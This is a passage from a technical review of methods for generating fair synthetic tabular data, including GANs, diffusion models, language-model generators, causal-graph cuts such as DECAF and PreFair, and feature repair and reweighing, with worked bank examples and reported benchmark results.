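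These averages come from five synthetic tables, and the table gap had a standard deviation of 0.030. Random sampling would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.004 in tables of about 49,000 rows, so most of the variation must come from the training. The standard deviation for the ordinary GAN's tables was only 0.003, which suggests that training against D₂ causes the instability. The average improvement over the ordinary GAN is too large to be chance, but a publisher releases one table, whose gap might be near zero or near 0.1. The publisher would have to test that table on real people before releasing it.

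### TabFairGAN: a penalty on the outcome gap

Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, replaced the second discriminator with a direct penalty. Their GAN has a generator and a single critic, a network that scores how realistic a row is. The generator creates every column, including S. It trains first for realism alone, and in a second phase its loss becomes

−E[critic's score] + λ [P(Ŷ = 1 | Ŝ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Ŝ = 0)]

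where group 1 is the favoured group. The bracket is the table gap, which a program can calculate for each batch of rows. This is simpler and more stable than a second contest, but the penalty covers only Y. Nothing in it discourages the generator from keeping every link between X and S.

The penalty can be negative, so the loss keeps falling as the gap drops below zero and the table favours the other group. Only the critic's score then limits this shift. The penalty's weight therefore needs careful tuning, and Rajabi and Garibay used a different one for each dataset, from 0.5 on Adult to 2.5 on law school records.

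The generator was trained five times per dataset, and a decision tree was fitted to each table. The figures after ± are standard deviations. For COMPAS, the outcome is the commercial risk score, divided into high and low, not a new arrest.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Gap in real table | Gap in synthetic table | Classifier's gap | Accuracy, real training data | Accuracy, synthetic training data |
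|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.195 | 0.009 ± 0.027 | 0.082 ± 0.038 | 0.816 | 0.773 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.126 | 0.001 ± 0.011 | 0.060 ± 0.056 | 0.879 | 0.854 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.258 | 0.009 ± 0.102 | 0.208 ± 0.072 | 0.903 | 0.860 |
| Law school, race | 0.302 | 0.024 ± 0.036 | 0.153 ± 0.072 | 0.854 | 0.847 |

In every dataset the classifier's gap is several times the table gap. The discrepancy is widest on COMPAS, where Rajabi and Garibay traced it to a column recording each defendant's recommended level of supervision. That column has a correlation of 0.757 with the risk score, and they concluded that proxies were carrying the disparity. The average COMPAS table gap also understates how far individual tables were from parity. The standard deviation was 0.102, so a typical table was about 0.1 away from parity, in one direction or the other, and the errors cancelled out in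 the mean. Eitan and colleagues later found the same kind of discrepancy between the classifier and table gaps in their own tests of TabFairGAN.

The method does not always produce a usable table. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) compared generators on data with sex as the protected attribute. The classifier trained on TabFairGAN's table had an AUC of 0.501 on real records, no better than chance, compared with 0.677 for one trained on real data.

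### FLDGM: an independent latent space

A generator can work with a compressed version of the rows that contains no information about S, instead of correcting finished rows. *Fair Latent Deep Generative Models (FLDGMs) for Syntax-Agnostic and Fair Synthetic Data* (Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and Heintz, 2023) does this in three stages.

First they train an encoder, which turns each real row into a short vector Z, called its latent representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the row. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and subtracts a penalty, with weight 7, for the dependence between Z and S:

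V²(z, s) = ∫∫ |p(z, s) − p(z) p(s)|² dz ds

This is zero only when Z and S are independent. A GAN or a diffusion model then learns to generate new latent vectors, which the decoder turns into rows. The fairness penalty applies only in the first stage, so it does not interfere with training the generator, and one encoder can serve several kinds of generator.

The latent vector Z represents X and Y together. Making Z independent of S does not guarantee that the generated X and Y are independent of S, because the decoder also receives S and can restore the link. In the example of the bank with two postcodes, suppose Z is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of S. The decoder could place members of group 1 in postcode A when Z is below 0.8 and members of group 0 there when Z is below 0.2, which would reproduce the segregation exactly. Training favours such a decoder because using S makes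 the rebuilt rows more accurate.

In experiments with images of handwritten digits, for example, where colour was the protected attribute, the same latent vector produced a blue, green or red digit depending on the colour supplied to the decoder. The researchers intended this for the digits, but the equivalent in a table would be a row that acquires a typical woman's occupation when the decoder receives "female".

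In the published results on Adult, random forests trained on FLDGM tables and tested on real data had gaps of 0.000 or 0.001, against 0.180 for training on real data, and AUCs between 0.762 and 0.795, against 0.807. One version had a precision of 0.762 and a recall of 0.998. If low income is the class being scored, these figures nearly match those of a classifier that predicts low income for everyone, since about 76% of the people in Adult have a low income. Such a classifier has no gap whatever the table contains. The other versions had lower recall, so this does not explain every result. Hyrup and colleagues could not reproduce the paper's results. They found that AUC fell by 31% on average over four census datasets when they trained on FLDGM's tables instead of real data.

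### Penalising dependence in every column

Hyrup and colleagues object that a penalty on one outcome addresses unfairness in only one use of the data. A dataset corrected for loan decisions may still be unfair when used to predict income. Their generator, FLIP, therefore treats all non-protected columns alike and aims to make them jointly independent of S.

FLIP combines an autoencoder with a diffusion model that generates latent vectors. The autoencoder trains for quality in the first phase. In the second, its loss penalises deviation from the first-phase version and, with weight λ, differences between the groups. FLIP measures those differences by comparing how the network's internal values vary together in each group, using a rescaled form of HSIC. It makes this comparison in the latent space, at the decoder's output and in the rebuilt columns, so unlike FLDGM it also penalises dependence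 that the decoder reintroduces.

A perfect score on this similarity measure does not prove independence. The paper's linear form compares products of pairs of internal values. If every value in one group were the negative of the corresponding value in the other, the products would be the same and the groups would count as identical. An auditor therefore still has to train a classifier to predict S from the finished table.

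FLIP also provides differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. To achieve this, training adds random noise, and a smaller value of the parameter ε makes the guarantee stricter. For fairness, each training batch represents both groups equally, so training uses records from the smaller group more often, which increases their privacy risk. Hyrup and colleagues therefore adjust the noise for each group.

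With λ = 4 and ε = 3, the balanced error rate (BER) for predicting S from the synthetic columns was 68% higher than on the real data, on average over the four datasets. For TabFairGAN it was 7% higher. The AUC for each dataset's usual outcome, measured on real test records, fell by 10%. A large percentage rise can still leave the BER low. For example, a BER of 0.15, roughly that of Adult, would reach 0.25 after a 68% rise, and a classifier could still produce a gap of 0.50 between the synthetic groups.

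As a more direct test, Hyrup and colleagues predicted each column of the Adult dataset in turn and measured the difference between predictions for men and women. The differences generally shrank as λ grew, though not for every column. FLIP did better than the other generators on most columns, especially marital status, family relationship, age and weekly hours. The others mostly did well on income, their intended target, and hardly changed the differences for other columns.

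For family relationship to be completely independent of sex, the value "wife" must be as common among men as among women, so FLIP can produce records of male wives. Hyrup and colleagues suggest that users could remove columns tied to S by definition before fitting the generator.

They also found that noise weakened the fairness training somewhat, especially when λ was small, because it can hide the patterns that the penalty is meant to remove. *SAFES* (Giddens, Lang and Liu, 2024) keeps the two separate by generating a private table first and then applying a fairness correction to it. Since changing the output of a differentially private method doesn't weaken its privacy guarantee, the correction can also be applied to private tables that an institution has already released.

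### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted records, then generates new ones by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. The result can be steered during these steps without a fairness term in the training loss. Nagesh and colleagues report that they first tried such terms, which reduced the quality of the table for negligible gains in fairness.

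Their generator, FairDiffuseVQVAE, starts with an autoencoder that describes each row by a few entries from a learned codebook. A diffusion model then refines the autoencoder's rough version of the row. It receives S as an input, but during training the program hides S 30% of the time, so the model learns to predict the clean row both with and without knowledge of the group. When it generates a row, it combines the two predictions:

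prediction = (without S) + w [(with S) − (without S)]

This technique is called *classifier-free guidance*. With w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the group. With w above 1 it exaggerates whatever distinguishes the group, so raising w pushes the two groups apart, although Nagesh and colleagues argue that guidance pulls them closer together. Their reported experiments used w = 1, so there was no steering, and the program drew equal numbers of rows for each group.

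Bringing the groups together would require lowering w. At w = 0 the diffusion model ignores S. If it is well trained, it then draws rows from the real marginal distribution of X and Y and attaches a random group to each. The result would be a naive table, apart from any trace of S in the autoencoder's rough version. The technique as designed therefore makes neither Y nor X independent of S among real people.

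Classifiers trained on its tables and tested on real records treated groups more equally. Besides the ratio of approval rates, Nagesh and colleagues measured *equalised odds*, which requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Their score is the smaller of the two ratios between the groups, so 1 means the rates are equal. The score averaged 0.686 over Adult, Bank and COMPAS, against 0.402 for classifiers trained on real data.

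The reason may be that FairDiffuseVQVAE's tables reproduce single columns poorly, with an average mismatch of 0.194, compared with 0.015 for TabSyn, a diffusion model with no fairness mechanism. FairDiffuseVQVAE generates each row from codebook entries picked uniformly at random, although real rows use some entries far more than others, so many of its starting points resemble no real person. That probably distorts the columns and weakens their link with the outcome.

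### Language models

A publisher can ask a language model for a fair table without training a generator. *FairTabGen* (2025) gives GPT-4o fairness constraints and less than 1% of a health dataset, and reports better fairness with comparable performance. The evidence is preliminary, because the racial groups in the data were unevenly represented, and researchers cannot inspect or reliably rerun a closed commercial model. Recasens and colleagues note that researchers understand little about how biases in the available data spread into tables that language models write.

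Training gives more control. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, start from GReaT, a generator that writes each record as text ("age is 20") and fine-tunes a language model, here GPT-2, on the result. The user divides the columns into protected attributes, outcomes that should not depend on them, such as income and education, and everything else. With Y standing for the whole set of outcomes, training minimises

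I(S; Y) + β D(original generator‖new generator)

The first term is the mutual information between S and Y, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uncorrected generator. Here a larger weight β means more fidelity and less fairness.

Mutual information is usually hard to calculate for many columns. A language model makes it easier because it writes the columns one after another and assigns a probability to each value. The program can therefore score any row by

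reward = −log [P_G(y | s) / P_G(y)]

which is high when the outcome is unusual for the person's group. On Adult, 10.9% of women have a high income, compared with 23.9% of everybody, so a high-income woman gets a positive reward and a low-income woman a negative one. The first version of the method, UDF-DPO, generates rows, pairs those whose rewards differ enough, and fine-tunes the model to prefer the higher-scoring row in each pair.

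The second version, UDF-MIX, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes S first, then Y, then the other columns. UDF-MIX replaces the middle step with a mixture:

λ P_G(y) + (1 − λ) P_G(y | s)

A small network chooses λ between 0 and 1 for each group. When λ = 1, the program draws the outcome without regard to S. Li and colleagues prove that the sum of the remaining mutual information and the divergence from the original generator never exceeds the initial mutual information.

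Both versions cover several outcomes and protected attributes at once, but the other columns can still depend on S. In the loan file, the bank approved 75% of northerners and 25% of southerners, and most of group 1 lived in the north. If UDF-MIX drew the loan with λ = 1, half of each group would be approved in the table. It would then draw the area given the group and the loan, as in the real records. In both groups, approved people would still be more likely than refused people to live in the north. A classifier trained only on area would give scores of 0.68 for the north and 0.32 for the south. The gap in average scores among real applicants would fall from 0.30 to 0.21, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would still approve 80% of group 1 and 20% of the other group.

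Li and colleagues trained neural networks on each table for two tasks on Adult and measured the gap in predictions, presumably on held-out real records. FairGAN and TabFairGAN had been fitted to protect sex in predictions of income, while the language-model methods had also been set up to protect race in predictions of education. The rows for the language-model methods use β = 0.1.

| Training data | Income gap by sex | Accuracy | AUC | Education gap by race | Accuracy |
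|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.198 | 84.1% | 0.905 | 0.073 | 69.8% |
| GReaT | 0.173 | 84.3% | 0.894 | 0.071 | 67.6% |
| FairGAN | 0.063 | 75.7% | 0.744 | 0.229 | 44.4% |
| TabFairGAN | 0.042 | 80.6% | 0.834 | 0.081 | 68.4% |
| UDF-DPO | 0.014 | 76.4% | 0.817 | 0.020 | 66.3% |
| UDF-MIX | 0.060 | 82.1% | 0.864 | 0.034 | 66.3% |

The two GANs did not reduce the gap in education, and FairGAN's table was nearly useless for predicting education. UDF-DPO had the smallest gaps, but its 76.4% accuracy on income is about what predicting a low income for everybody would give, so some of its parity may come from predicting very few high incomes. UDF-MIX kept more of the accuracy and left a gap of 0.060, about a third of GReaT's.

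## How can a generator block some paths from the protected attribute and keep others?

A penalty on dependence treats every link between S and the outcome Y alike. If women in a dataset earn less partly because they work fewer hours and partly because employers pay them less for the same work, the penalty pushes the generator to remove both differences. A publisher that wants to keep the part it considers legitimate needs a model of how S affects Y, usually a causal graph.

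### Causal graphs and admissible features

The arrows in a causal graph run from each cause to its direct effects. The columns with arrows into a column are its *parents*, and a *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. No path leads back to its starting point, so a program can generate a row in causal order, filling in each column after its parents. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor for each column:

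P(x₁, …, x_d) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(x_d | parents of x_d)

S can reach Y by several directed paths, and some of them may be acceptable. Van Breugel and colleagues contrast the redlining chain, from race to postcode to loan, with a chain from education to résumé to job. Few people would object to an employer reading résumés. The two chains have the same shape, so an algorithm given only the graph cannot distinguish them, and a person has to decide which is acceptable. Van Breugel and colleagues also describe a college that appears to favour men only because women apply to more competitive courses. Anyone who considers choice of course a fair reason for the difference in admissions would want to keep it.

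An *admissible feature* is one through which the publisher accepts an influence of S on the outcome Y. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) uses a condition called *justifiable fairness*, which lets S affect Y only through such features. When an applicant's admissible features are fixed at any chosen values, changing S must not change the chance of a positive decision, no matter which other features, if any, are also fixed. The condition holds if every directed path from S to Y contains at least one admissible feature.

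### Three cuts

Removing arrows from the graph gives three versions of fairness:

- The *direct cut* removes only the arrow from S to Y.
- The *selective cut* removes every path from S to Y except those through admissible features.
- The *full cut* removes every path.

The selective cut becomes the direct cut if every feature is admissible and the full cut if none is. With the direct cut, if S and Y both influence a third column, the publisher must also remove the arrow to that column from either S or Y. Otherwise, a classifier can combine S with that column to predict Y.

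Suppose a bank has 500 applicants from each of two groups. In group 1, 60% have a diploma and 80% live in postcode A. In group 0, 40% have a diploma and 20% live in A. Everyone else lives in postcode B. Diploma and postcode are unrelated within each group. The staff approve 20% of applicants from group 0 who live in B and have no diploma. A diploma raises the approval rate by 30 percentage points, living in A by 20, and belonging to group 1 by 10. The approval rate is therefore 64% in group 1 and 36% in group 0. Diplomas account for 6 points of the 28-point gap, postcodes for 12, and group membership itself for 10.

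The publisher considers the diploma admissible and the postcode inadmissible. The table shows the average scores that real applicants get from a classifier trained on each version of the data.

| Training data | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records, group included | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Group column deleted | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Direct cut | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Selective cut | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
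| Full cut | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the publisher deletes the protected column, diploma and postcode absorb part of group 1's advantage through omitted-variable bias. Cutting the direct link instead removes that advantage from the outcomes, so the other columns cannot absorb it.

Approval rates can still differ between groups after the selective cut. The classifier then scores people with a diploma at 0.65 and everyone else at 0.35, so a lender that approves everyone above 0.5 approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0.

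### DECAF: one network per column

DECAF, the generator that van Breugel and colleagues built, makes these cuts after training.

1. The user supplies a causal graph, which may come from experts or from an algorithm that estimates it from data.
2. Each column gets its own small network, whose only inputs are the column's parents and a random number.
3. The program fills in a row in causal order, passing each generated value on to the networks that need it.
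4. All the networks train together against one discriminator, which judges complete rows as in an ordinary GAN.
5. At generation time, the publisher chooses which arrows to cut. For each one, the program gives the receiving network a stand-in for the missing parent, usually a random draw from that parent's own distribution.

The stand-in affects only the cut arrow. If the publisher cuts the arrow from sex to income, the income network receives a random sex, but a synthetic woman is still recorded as a woman, and her sex still influences her occupation. Because the cut needs no retraining, a publisher can produce several tables from one trained model, each for a different outcome or definition of fairness.

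At the bank whose staff approve 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, a stand-in group drawn at random would give everyone a 50% chance of approval, which spreads the discrimination over both groups. Using group 1 as a fixed stand-in would give everyone a 70% chance. Van Breugel and colleagues compared the two methods on the credit dataset after changing some approvals for one ethnic group to refusals. Both methods removed the direct effect of ethnicity, but the random draws produced rows less like the data before this change. They recommend the fixed value when the publisher knows which group suffered discrimination.

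On Adult, they counted occupation, education, work class and weekly hours as admissible, and removed the links from marital status and family relationship to income. The gap between real men and women was 0.198 with no cut, 0.054 with the direct cut, 0.039 with the selective cut and 0.001 with the full cut. On the credit data, the direct cut alone reduced the gap from 0.511 to 0.099, as expected when most of the discrimination is direct. The full cut reduced it to 0.011.

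### PreFair: pairs that the program never counts

DECAF as tested gives no formal privacy guarantee. *PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2023) added the selective cut to MST, a differentially private generator introduced in *Winning the NIST Contest* (2021). MST stands for maximum spanning tree, which joins all the columns using the strongest links without forming loops.

MST first counts the values in each column and adds noise. It then estimates how strongly each pair of columns is related and joins pairs one at a time until the columns form a tree. Always taking the strongest pair could reveal something about individuals, so MST chooses at random, favouring stronger pairs. It then makes noisy counts of the chosen pairs and generates rows that match them.

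In a tree, exactly one route connects any two columns, so if the program has not counted a pair, the table can relate those columns only through the columns between them on that route. PreFair uses this to control what passes from the protected attribute S to the outcome Y. Before selecting which pairs to count, it excludes every pair that joins an outcome to a column that is neither admissible nor another outcome. In Pujol and colleagues' example from Adult, ordinary MST links sex directly to income, while PreFair's tree runs from sex to education to income. In PreFair's table, sex therefore doesn't help predict income once education is known.

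PreFair blocks the unwanted paths slightly less completely than DECAF. In the bank example with diplomas, it would measure how loans vary with diplomas across both groups together. People with diplomas are more often in group 1 and more often live in A, so the measured effect of a diploma would include part of the advantage of being in group 1 and part of the advantage of living in A. The gap in average scores would then be 0.07 instead of 0.06.

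Pujol and colleagues trained classifiers on PreFair's tables and tested them on real records. They measured differences between the groups in positive predictions, true positive rates and true negative rates. In their detailed comparison, these differences averaged 45% of those under ordinary MST. Among people with the same admissible features, they averaged 20% of those under MST. A generator that blocks only some paths should leave more of the overall difference, because the groups still differ in their admissible features.

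In *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis*, Ghahramanpour and Milani (2026) argue that PreFair forbids more pairs than it needs to. Their method, PrivCI, checks each pair while it builds the tree and rejects only those that would complete a route from S to Y that contains no admissible feature. PrivCI's tables were closer to the real data than PreFair's on most of the five datasets they tried, and the link between S and Y at fixed admissible values was equally weak.

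The looser rule can still fail, however, because it applies only to the table's own tree. Suppose the tree for the bank runs from group to diploma to loan to postcode. Every route from group to loan passes through the diploma, so PrivCI would allow this tree. A classifier would then use both diploma and postcode to predict the loan. Among real applicants, postcode still depends on the group, and the gap in average scores would be 0.22, as large as if the publisher had only deleted the group column.

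PrivCI would probably avoid that tree, because the strongest pair is group and postcode, and once the program has joined them it cannot link postcode to loan. The risk comes from features that predict the outcome better than they predict the group. PreFair's stricter rule prevents the problem as long as there is only one outcome, because that outcome can be linked only to admissible columns. In Ghahramanpour and Milani's tests, PrivCI's classifiers came closer to equalised odds than PreFair's on two datasets, with no clear difference on the other three, so the tests do not show that PrivCI is less fair in practice.

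### A penalty for counterfactual changes

Abroshan, Khalili and Elliott, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Synthetic Data Generation* (2022), define fairness for individuals. A generator is *counterfactually fair* if a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to the other group, with everything about them that S did not cause held fixed. Their GAN takes a group s and random noise u, which stands for the person's unobserved qualities. For each row, the program generates the outcome twice, once for each group with the same u, and adds a penalty to the generator's loss:

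λ [G_Y(u, s) − G_Y(u, 1 − s)]²

where G_Y is the generated outcome. With a more detailed causal graph, the program flips S, recalculates every column that S influences, and compares the two outcomes at the end. This penalty makes no exception for admissible features.

They tested it on the records of 21,790 American law students, with race as the protected attribute and the first-year grade as the outcome. To measure how a change of race would affect the classifiers' predictions, they fitted a separate model that predicted each student's test scores under another race. Changing white students to Black moved the predicted grades least for the classifier trained on the fair table, and second least for a model trained on real data without race or gender.

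The test has two limitations. The model that produced the altered students relies on the same causal graph as the method, so the test could not reveal an error in that graph. The classifier trained on the fair table also received race and gender as inputs, so part of its fairness may come from using race to offset the proxies, which a classifier without race and gender as inputs could not do.

### Ten generators compared

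Van Breugel and colleagues expected their cuts to work in other generators but tried them only in DECAF. Golob and colleagues tested the idea on ten generators from four families. The first has three private generators that work from counts, including MST. The second has GANs with one network per column, such as DECAF, and the third replaces each of those networks with a small diffusion model. The fourth uses TabPFN to predict each column from its parents, with the real records as examples.

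For the three families that follow a causal graph, the program replaces cut parents with random values, as in DECAF. For generators that work from counts, it does not measure any pair that would complete a forbidden route. Golob and colleagues ran every generator with no cut and with each of the three cuts, on Adult and COMPAS. They used three lists of protected and admissible features for each dataset, three levels of privacy for the private generators, and five random starting points, for a total of 2,640 runs. They compared each run with a cut to the otherwise identical run without one.

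The table shows the average gap among real people for each family, excluding runs whose classifiers had learned too little before any cut. The private generators are set to a middle level of privacy.

| Family and dataset | No cut | Direct cut | Selective cut | Full cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, Adult | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| GANs, Adult | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Diffusion, Adult | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.039 | 0.025 |
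| TabPFN, Adult | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| Counts, COMPAS | 0.234 | 0.192 | 0.178 | 0.168 |
| GANs, COMPAS | 0.254 | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| Diffusion, COMPAS | 0.218 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| TabPFN, COMPAS | 0.338 | 0.226 | 0.225 | 0.104 |

On Adult, the direct cut did almost nothing, which fits Xu and Zhang's results for classifiers that never used sex. But van Breugel and colleagues found in their own test that it removed nearly three-quarters of the gap. Their synthetic table may have had weaker links between income and the proxies, since Golob and colleagues found that DECAF reproduces relationships between pairs of columns poorly.

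The selective cut was far more effective on Adult, removing 76% of the gap for the diffusion generators and 78% for the GANs. Some of that reduction comes from the classifiers becoming less accurate. In a larger study of 11 datasets, Golob and colleagues randomly scrambled the outcomes until classifiers lost as much AUC as they had under a cut. For the diffusion generators, scrambling alone reduced the gap by 75% as much as the selective cut did, and 96% as much as the full cut did.

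On COMPAS, the selective cut hardly improved on the direct one because it removed only slightly more arrows, an average of 1.67 per run against 1.33. The difference was small because previous offences and the seriousness of the charge were mostly listed as admissible. On Adult, the selective cut removed an average of 4 arrows per run and the direct cut 0.75. For the GANs on COMPAS, the selective cut's average reduction was 0.035 with a margin of error of 0.038, so it may have had no effect.

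The generators that work from counts kept the largest gaps on Adult, probably because PrivCI's rule stops them from completing a route from S to Y but still lets them link Y to features that depend on S only in the real population. Golob and colleagues also describe 15 matched pairs of runs on Adult in which cutting the direct link between S and income changed nothing, because these generators had not made that link.

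Stronger privacy did not make the cuts less effective. Across the six private generators, the average gap after the selective cut stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 at all three privacy levels.

### Who decides what is admissible?

On COMPAS, Pujol and colleagues treat previous offences and the seriousness of the charge as admissible, while Ghahramanpour and Milani treat both as inadmissible and accept only age. There is a case for each view, since past offences help to predict new ones but the record also reflects whom the police chose to arrest. On Adult, van Breugel and colleagues accept occupation, a standard example of a proxy for sex, while Golob and colleagues' narrowest list has only years of education and weekly hours.

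A publisher could therefore produce almost any gap between those of the direct and full cuts by editing the list, and could call each result fair. Van Breugel and colleagues reply that fairness depends on the task and context and needs careful public debate. Their method at least makes the publisher write the choice down, though that does not mean a court would accept it. The publisher can also change the list later and generate a new table without retraining.

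Private generators make it harder to revise the choice of acceptable features, because each new table weakens the privacy guarantee. Pujol and colleagues therefore use one table for several outcomes, but a feature that is acceptable for predicting one outcome then counts as acceptable for all of them. In one of their examples, income and family relationship are both outcomes, so PreFair can link the two directly. A classifier that predicts income could then use the values "husband" and "wife" on real people.

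### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

Nobody knows the true causal graph for most datasets. In the bank example with diplomas, suppose the publisher's graph lacks the arrow from group to postcode. The full cut would then remove the links from diploma and group to the loan but keep the one from postcode. The synthetic table would show no gap, but real applicants would face a gap of 0.12.

Van Breugel and colleagues reply that DECAF does not need the exact graph. Training can reach the real distribution with any graph whose implied independences hold in the data, even if some arrows point the wrong way. The direct and full cuts also need only certain statements about dependence to be correct, though some other definitions of fairness rely on the direction of the arrows. All their experiments used estimated graphs.

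They also tested the method on randomly altered graphs. An algorithm had found 40 arrows in the credit data, and they removed up to 12, added up to 25 or reversed up to 10 at random, with ten runs for each setting. Removing arrows made the synthetic rows less realistic, while adding or reversing them did little harm. Blocking paths from the protected attribute still reduced the disparity.

This is weak evidence about missing proxies. The researchers injected the discrimination directly, and the graph contained only one indirect link to cut. They also ruled out adding any arrow that would have created a new indirect path from ethnicity to the credit decision. A test of the bank's problem would need data in which most of the disparity runs through proxies, and a graph that omits some of them.

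An unmeasured common cause can also link S to a proxy. For example, where families settled generations ago may explain both their descendants' ethnicity and their postcode, even if neither causes the other. A rule that cuts only directed paths from S would then leave the link between postcode and loan in place. Van Breugel and colleagues' formal condition is stricter, since it removes the link between Y and any column that depends on S, whatever the reason. On Adult, however, they remove this link only for columns that sex influences according to the graph, and Golob and colleagues also work with directed paths.

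Van Breugel and colleagues say that their method extends to graphs with hidden causes if the order of generation still fits the data, but that counterfactual definitions would need a correction that is not generally possible. To test a hidden cause, they deleted education level from the credit data and the graph, and the cuts still reduced the gap about as much as FairGAN did. But they had set the algorithm to allow ethnicity no causes, so education level could not have been a common cause of ethnicity and another feature.

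Zheng and colleagues avoid the graph with CausalPre, a method that edits real records instead of generating new ones. It estimates the distribution from small, overlapping sets of columns, then changes values until S can affect the outcome only through admissible features. They warn that enforcing independence by itself can falsify the records. In their example, an employer hires men for manual work more often than women of equal strength. A program could make hiring independent of sex at each level of strength by recording every man as strong and every woman as weak. CausalPre is meant to correct the hiring decisions while keeping the realistic spread of strength. The user must still decide which columns are admissible.

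## Should the correction be made in the generator, in the table or in the classifier?

DECAF and PreFair make the correction in the generator, while CausalPre edits a finished table. Anyone training a classifier on the table can also constrain the training or change the classifier's decisions afterwards. The choice determines who has to make the correction and whether a lender needs to know each applicant's group.

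### Repairing the features

Feldman and colleagues, who devised the test based on the balanced error rate, also proposed a remedy that changes the features but not the outcomes. For a numerical column and two groups, the method ranks each person within their own group, finds the values at that rank in both groups, and replaces the person's value with the midpoint of the two.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores that average 550 for women and 400 for men, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 were each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. The order within each group stays the same, so a college can still pick the strongest members of each group.

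A *partial repair* moves each value only a fraction λ of the way, which keeps more of the information that predicts the outcome. On Adult, a full repair lowered the average of the classifier's accuracy on high and low earners from about 74% to 72%. On German credit records, the same measure fell from about 72% to 50%, which is chance. The method needs values that can be ranked, so Feldman and colleagues left out columns such as occupation.

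Real applicants' features need the same repair. Suppose a college learns from the repaired scores to admit everyone above 475, a rule that admits half of each repaired group. If the real scores follow bell curves, applying the rule to them directly admits 77% of the women and 7% of the men. To repair an applicant's score, the college must know the applicant's sex, because a score of 500 becomes 625 for a man and about 438 for a woman. A publisher who repairs a synthetic table before releasing it therefore cannot rely on the repair unless every user repairs its own applicants' features in the same way.

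The groups used for ranking need not be the protected groups. Feldman and colleagues cite the Texas Top 10% Rule, which admitted the top tenth of each high school class to the University of Texas. The university needed to know an applicant's school, which correlates with race, but not the applicant's race.

### Repairing all the columns together

Feldman and colleagues repair each column separately, so combinations of columns can still reveal the group. In the two-coin example, both groups already have the same share of heads on each coin, so the repair would change nothing and the coins together would still identify everybody's group.

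Del Barrio and colleagues treat the columns jointly, using *optimal transport*, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total change. The program matches records in one group with records in the other to minimise the sum of squared differences across all columns. It then replaces both records in a match with a weighted average of the two. When the groups differ in size, some records have several matches. The program can average the results for such a record into one new record, which leaves small differences between the groups, or keep a weighted version for each match, which makes the repaired groups identical.

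They trained two classifiers on five numerical columns of Adult and then repaired only the 2,500 test records. The table shows the rate at which women were predicted to have a high income divided by the rate for men, and the share of predictions that were wrong.

| Repair of the test records | Ratio, logistic regression | Errors, logistic regression | Ratio, random forest | Errors, random forest |
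|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20.6% | 0.48 | 16.8% |
| Column by column | 0.94 | 21.3% | 1.09 | 21.5% |
| Joint, one new record each | 0.94 | 21.8% | 1.10 | 22.7% |
| Joint, several weighted versions | 1.00 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% |

The ratio in the last row is exactly 1 because the method gives both groups the same records. The confidence intervals for the column-by-column repair also include 1, so this experiment does not show that combinations of columns mattered on Adult. A lender would also have trouble using several weighted versions of one applicant, since it might approve some and refuse others, and would have to pick one at random.

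Del Barrio and colleagues found a flaw in partial repair as well. Suppose everyone in one group has a value between 2 and 3, and everyone in the other between −3 and −2. Moving everybody 80% of the way to the common distribution still leaves no overlap, so a classifier could identify each person's group perfectly. They propose a *random repair*, which fully repairs each person's record with probability λ and otherwise leaves it alone. Any gap between the groups in decisions based on the repaired records is then at most 1 − λ. On Adult, the confidence interval for logistic regression's ratio reached 0.8 with a random repair of 30% of the records. To get there, a partial repair had to move every value 55% of the way, and it caused slightly more errors.

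### Weights, constraints and changed decisions

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe *reweighing*, which changes how much each training record counts. The documentation of Holistic AI, a fairness software library, gives the weight as the expected frequency of a combination of group and outcome, if the two were unrelated, divided by its observed frequency:

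w(s, y) = P(S = s) P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y)

For the bank whose staff ignore postcodes, reweighing gives approvals in group 0 and refusals in group 1 a weight of 1.67, and all other records 0.71. The weighted approval rate is then 50% in both groups and in both postcodes, so a classifier learns nothing from the postcode and the gap disappears. Reweighing does much less for the loan file, where the bank based its decisions on area. A classifier that uses only the area gives the same scores as after UDF-MIX, the language-model method, and a cut-off of 0.5 still leaves a gap of 0.60.

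For training programs that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others. A publisher could do the same before releasing a table. They tested their classifiers on unmodified records, since neither weighting nor resampling requires changing real applicants' features or knowing their group.

*Constrained training* limits the gap while the classifier learns. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats this as a game between a learner, which trains a classifier on weighted records, and an auditor, which raises the penalty for whichever fairness condition the classifier violates most. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) explains that each weight reflects a record's effect on both the errors and the fairness conditions. The method is called *exponentiated gradient* after the auditor's rule for raising penalties.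 A simpler version, *grid search*, tries a range of fixed penalties and keeps the best result. Training requires S, but the finished classifier can make decisions without it.

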